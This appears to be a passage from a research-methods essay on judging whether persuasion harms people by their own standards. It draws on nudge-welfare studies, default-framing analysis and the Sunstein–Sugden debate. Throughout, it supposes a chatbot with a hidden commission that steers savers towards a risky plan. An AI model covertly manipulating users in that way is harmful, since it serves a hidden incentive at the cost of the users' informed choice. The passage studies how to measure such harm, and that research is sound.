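A saver who is asked whether she regrets her plan has to imagine how a different conversation would have gone. She may unrealistically imagine an adviser who would have predicted the market fall. To prevent this, the researcher can let her talk to the neutral chatbot after the debriefing, or show her what it told several other savers, before asking for her judgement.

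The extra advice is another influence, and because it comes last, people may give it too much weight. The researcher should show it to the control arm too, and could withhold it from a random half of each arm to see how much it changes the answers. The advice also needs to be short. In interviews for an early version of the interface in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, people rarely used a side panel that listed every tactic and incentive and could show how an assistant without the incentive might have replied. They found the amount of information overwhelming, and a one-page summary was easier to follow.

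### What people would pay

Economists can also find out whether people welcome an influence by asking what they would pay to receive or avoid it. *The Welfare Effects of Nudges* (Allcott and Kessler, 2019) applied this method to Home Energy Reports, letters that compare a household's energy use with its neighbours' and suggest ways to save energy.

Researchers usually judge such energy reports by how much energy they save for the money spent. This leaves out the burdens on recipients, such as time, insulation, colder rooms and perhaps guilt. The experiment covered 19,929 customers of a gas company in New York State, about half of whom received up to four reports over the winter of 2014–15. The last report came with a survey that offered another winter of reports or cheques of various sizes. The answers determined what each household received, so people had a reason to answer honestly. *The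 Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL, gives the example of a household that prefers four more reports and $9 to a cheque for $10, and so values the reports at $1 or more. A household that would rather have $9 alone than $10 and the reports would give up at least $1 to avoid them.

On average, households valued a second winter of reports at about $2.80. One in five would have paid $9 or more, but 34 per cent preferred not to receive the reports even for free. Reminding people in some surveys that the reports compared them with their neighbours lowered the average valuation by $0.69. Heavy energy users were more likely to say that the reports made them feel pressured or guilty. After everyone's costs were counted, the programme still produced a net gain of $0.77 per household. Leaving out the roughly $2.10 in money,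 time, comfort and psychological costs that recipients bore would have made the gain look almost four times as large.

The method also records how strongly people feel. Suppose ten users are deciding, after a debriefing, whether to keep a chatbot that earns a commission. Six value another year of it at $3 each, and four would pay $12 each to be rid of it. A majority endorses the chatbot, but its total value to the group is $18 − $48 = −$30. Money is an imperfect measure of strength of feeling, since a rich user can offer more than a poor one for the same relief. But a study that reports only the six endorsements would miss how strongly the other four object.

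In an earlier version of the paper, Allcott and Kessler (2016) explain that they trust the answers because households had received the reports for a year and knew what they were paying for, and because the prices they gave closely fitted their other opinions of the reports. But households might have come to value the reports because they had got used to them. The price is also for future reports, so it reflects whether a person would accept being influenced that way again, not whether she regrets what the last report led her to do.

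The method also suits letters better than hidden persuasion, because debriefing people means the persuasion is no longer hidden. The saver can only put a price on a chatbot whose commission she knows about, and she might pay to avoid that chatbot even if she is content with her plan.

### People whose choice doesn't vary

Arms that push people in opposite directions also let a researcher work out what some people want without asking them for a judgement. In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) assume that a choice reveals a person's preference if they would make it regardless of how the options are presented. They call such people consistent. But researchers normally see each person choose only once, so they can't tell who is consistent.

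In their example, a company wants to use its customers' data. When customers have to opt in, 40 per cent allow it, and when they have to opt out, 65 per cent allow it. If nobody rejects an option because it is the default, anyone who opts in would also have left the permission in place, so 40 per cent would share their data either way. Anyone who opts out would also not have opted in, so 35 per cent would refuse either way. The remaining 25 per cent go along with the default. Of the 75 per cent who would choose the same way under both defaults, 53 per cent (40/75) prefer to share.

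Applied to the two arms of savers, the calculation is

share who are consistent = 0.25 + (1 − 0.60) = 0.65,

share of these who prefer the risky plan = 0.25 / 0.65 ≈ 0.38.

When the chatbot pushed the steady plan, a share of 0.25 still chose the risky one. When the chatbot pushed the risky plan, 0.60 chose it and the other 0.40 chose the steady plan anyway. Most people whom neither chatbot could move therefore prefer the steady plan.

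The calculation needs the one-way assumption again. Goldin and Reck use the term frame-defiers for people who choose the opposite of what they are pushed towards, as some customers do with a pushy salesman. A defier takes the steady plan when pushed towards risk and the risky plan when pushed towards safety, so she looks consistent in either arm. If 10 per cent of savers are defiers, the researcher has to subtract 10 points from each group of apparently consistent savers, leaving 15 points for the risky plan and 30 for the steady one. The share who prefer the risky plan is then 33 per cent, not 38. Defiers always pull the estimate towards an even split, so if there are any, the true majority for the steady plan is larger than the estimate.

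Two of Goldin and Reck's other assumptions are harder to defend for a chatbot than for a default. One is that the presentation doesn't affect which option a person really prefers. A default seldom changes that preference, but a chatbot may, by giving people good reasons or changing their taste for risk. The other is that people who choose the same option in both situations aren't making the same mistake each time. If neither chatbot mentions the risky plan's fees, someone who chooses that plan either way may not know about them. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that their method would treat such a choice as the person's real preference.

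For a study of harm, the larger problem is that consistent people are the ones the chatbot failed to move. Goldin and Reck's pension data show how much this can matter. At a large American firm, 49.1 per cent of new employees joined the pension plan when they had to opt in, and 85.9 per cent stayed in when they were enrolled by default. So 63.2 per cent were consistent, and 77.7 per cent of these preferred to be in the plan. Estimating the preferences of the rest requires further assumptions, and the data can't show which are right. If employees who followed the default wanted the same as consistent colleagues of the same age, sex, race and pay, about 71 per cent of them preferred to join. If they followed the default because they had little at stake, the figure was 56 per cent.

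A researcher can learn more about easily influenced people by making some of them harder to influence. Goldin and Reck suggest varying something that affects how carefully people choose but not what they want, such as time pressure. In their example, the change raises the share of consistent customers from 75 to 95 per cent, and the share who consistently allow use of their data from 40 to 45 per cent. So only a quarter of the customers who became consistent (5 points out of 20) wanted to share their data, compared with 53 per cent of those who were consistent all along (40 out of 75). Giving a random half of the savers a week to decide might reveal a similar difference between the savers the chatbot could easily influence and the rest.

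### Informed and active choosers

In *Hayekian behavioral economics* (2021), Sunstein extends this idea to a general approach. He takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek the argument that planners know much less than the people they plan for. He suggests that policymakers who suspect people are choosing badly should look at what people choose in conditions that favour good judgement, rather than substitute their own preferences. He asks what consistent people choose, and what people choose when they are informed, choosing actively rather than drifting into an outcome, free of biases such as unrealistic optimism, and paying attention to everything relevant. He adds that these people mustn't otherwise differ from everybody else, a condition that seems hard to meet, judging by the pension data.

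Sugden (2021), in *How Hayekian is Sunstein's behavioral economics?*, replies that this is the old search for latent preferences under a new name. He argues that calling a choice biased still presupposes such preferences, and that psychologists haven't established that people have them. He also thinks Sunstein misreads Hayek, whose point was that individuals know things a planner can't find out, whereas Sunstein's approach is useful when the planner knows better than the individual.

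Sugden illustrates this with cars. Two manufacturers admitted in 2012 that they had overstated the fuel economy of some models. When the official ratings fell, buyers reduced what they would pay by only 15 to 38 cents for each extra dollar of expected fuel costs. Sunstein cites this to support the idea that buyers give too little attention to fuel costs. But a buyer may also judge fuel economy by the car she drives now, what friends have told her, or her own cautious driving, and after 2012 she had good reason to doubt official ratings. If so, she isn't making a mistake. Sugden would prefer that economists who correct such choices admit they are sometimes making people better off as judged by the economist.

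His objection has much more force against some of Sunstein's questions than others. To find out what unbiased savers choose, a researcher has to decide how much fear of loss counts as a bias, which means judging the savers' taste for risk. But she can find out what informed savers choose by telling them about the fees and the commission and letting them weigh these facts as they like. The saver's belief that she received impartial advice was false, whatever her latent preferences. In an experiment, the researcher can also meet Sunstein's condition by randomly assigning who gets the information and who has to choose actively.

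An arm of informed savers gives the researcher a benchmark. Suppose 32 per cent of them choose the risky plan, close to the 30 per cent of controls. If 55 per cent of the influenced savers still prefer it after a debriefing with the same information, the facts can't explain the difference. Something in the conversation must be sustaining their approval, perhaps a false belief the debriefing missed, a changed taste, or an attachment to a choice already made. But if most informed savers choose the risky plan too, the chatbot may have moved people towards something they would have wanted anyway. Any one saver may be in the minority in either case, so the researcher also has to ask her.

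### What a study should report

For readers to treat a result as harm by people's own judgement, a study should report:

- the choices in every arm before the conversation, after it and after the debriefing, including the arm that received neutral advice;
- the full text of the debriefing and the questions, and how many people passed a test of whether they had understood it;
- endorsement and regret in every arm, with separate answers about the outcome and the means;
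- excess regret with its margin of error and, if the researchers divide it by the share of people moved, their reasons for believing that the influence worked in one direction and left other people's regret alone;
- the terms of any reversal offer, and how many people in each arm accepted it;
- the results of pushing people the other way, or the reason for not doing so;
- the answers at a later date, with the number of people in each arm who didn't reply.

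Researchers can use average scores on a measure such as the Decision Regret Scale instead of a yes-or-no regret rate, as long as they compare the averages between arms and don't just apply a cut-off to the influenced arm.

In the worked example, the researchers could report that the chatbot led about 30 more savers in every 100 to choose the risky plan, and that about 15 more in every 100 regretted their choice once they knew how they had come to make it. If savers in the influenced arm also took up the offer to switch more often than controls did, and still did so some months later, the researchers could fairly call this harm by the savers' own judgement. Without a control arm, the researchers could report only that a quarter of the savers had regrets. If they found no excess regret but had pushed people in only one direction, they shouldn't conclude that the chatbot did no harm, because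 savers might have approved of either plan.
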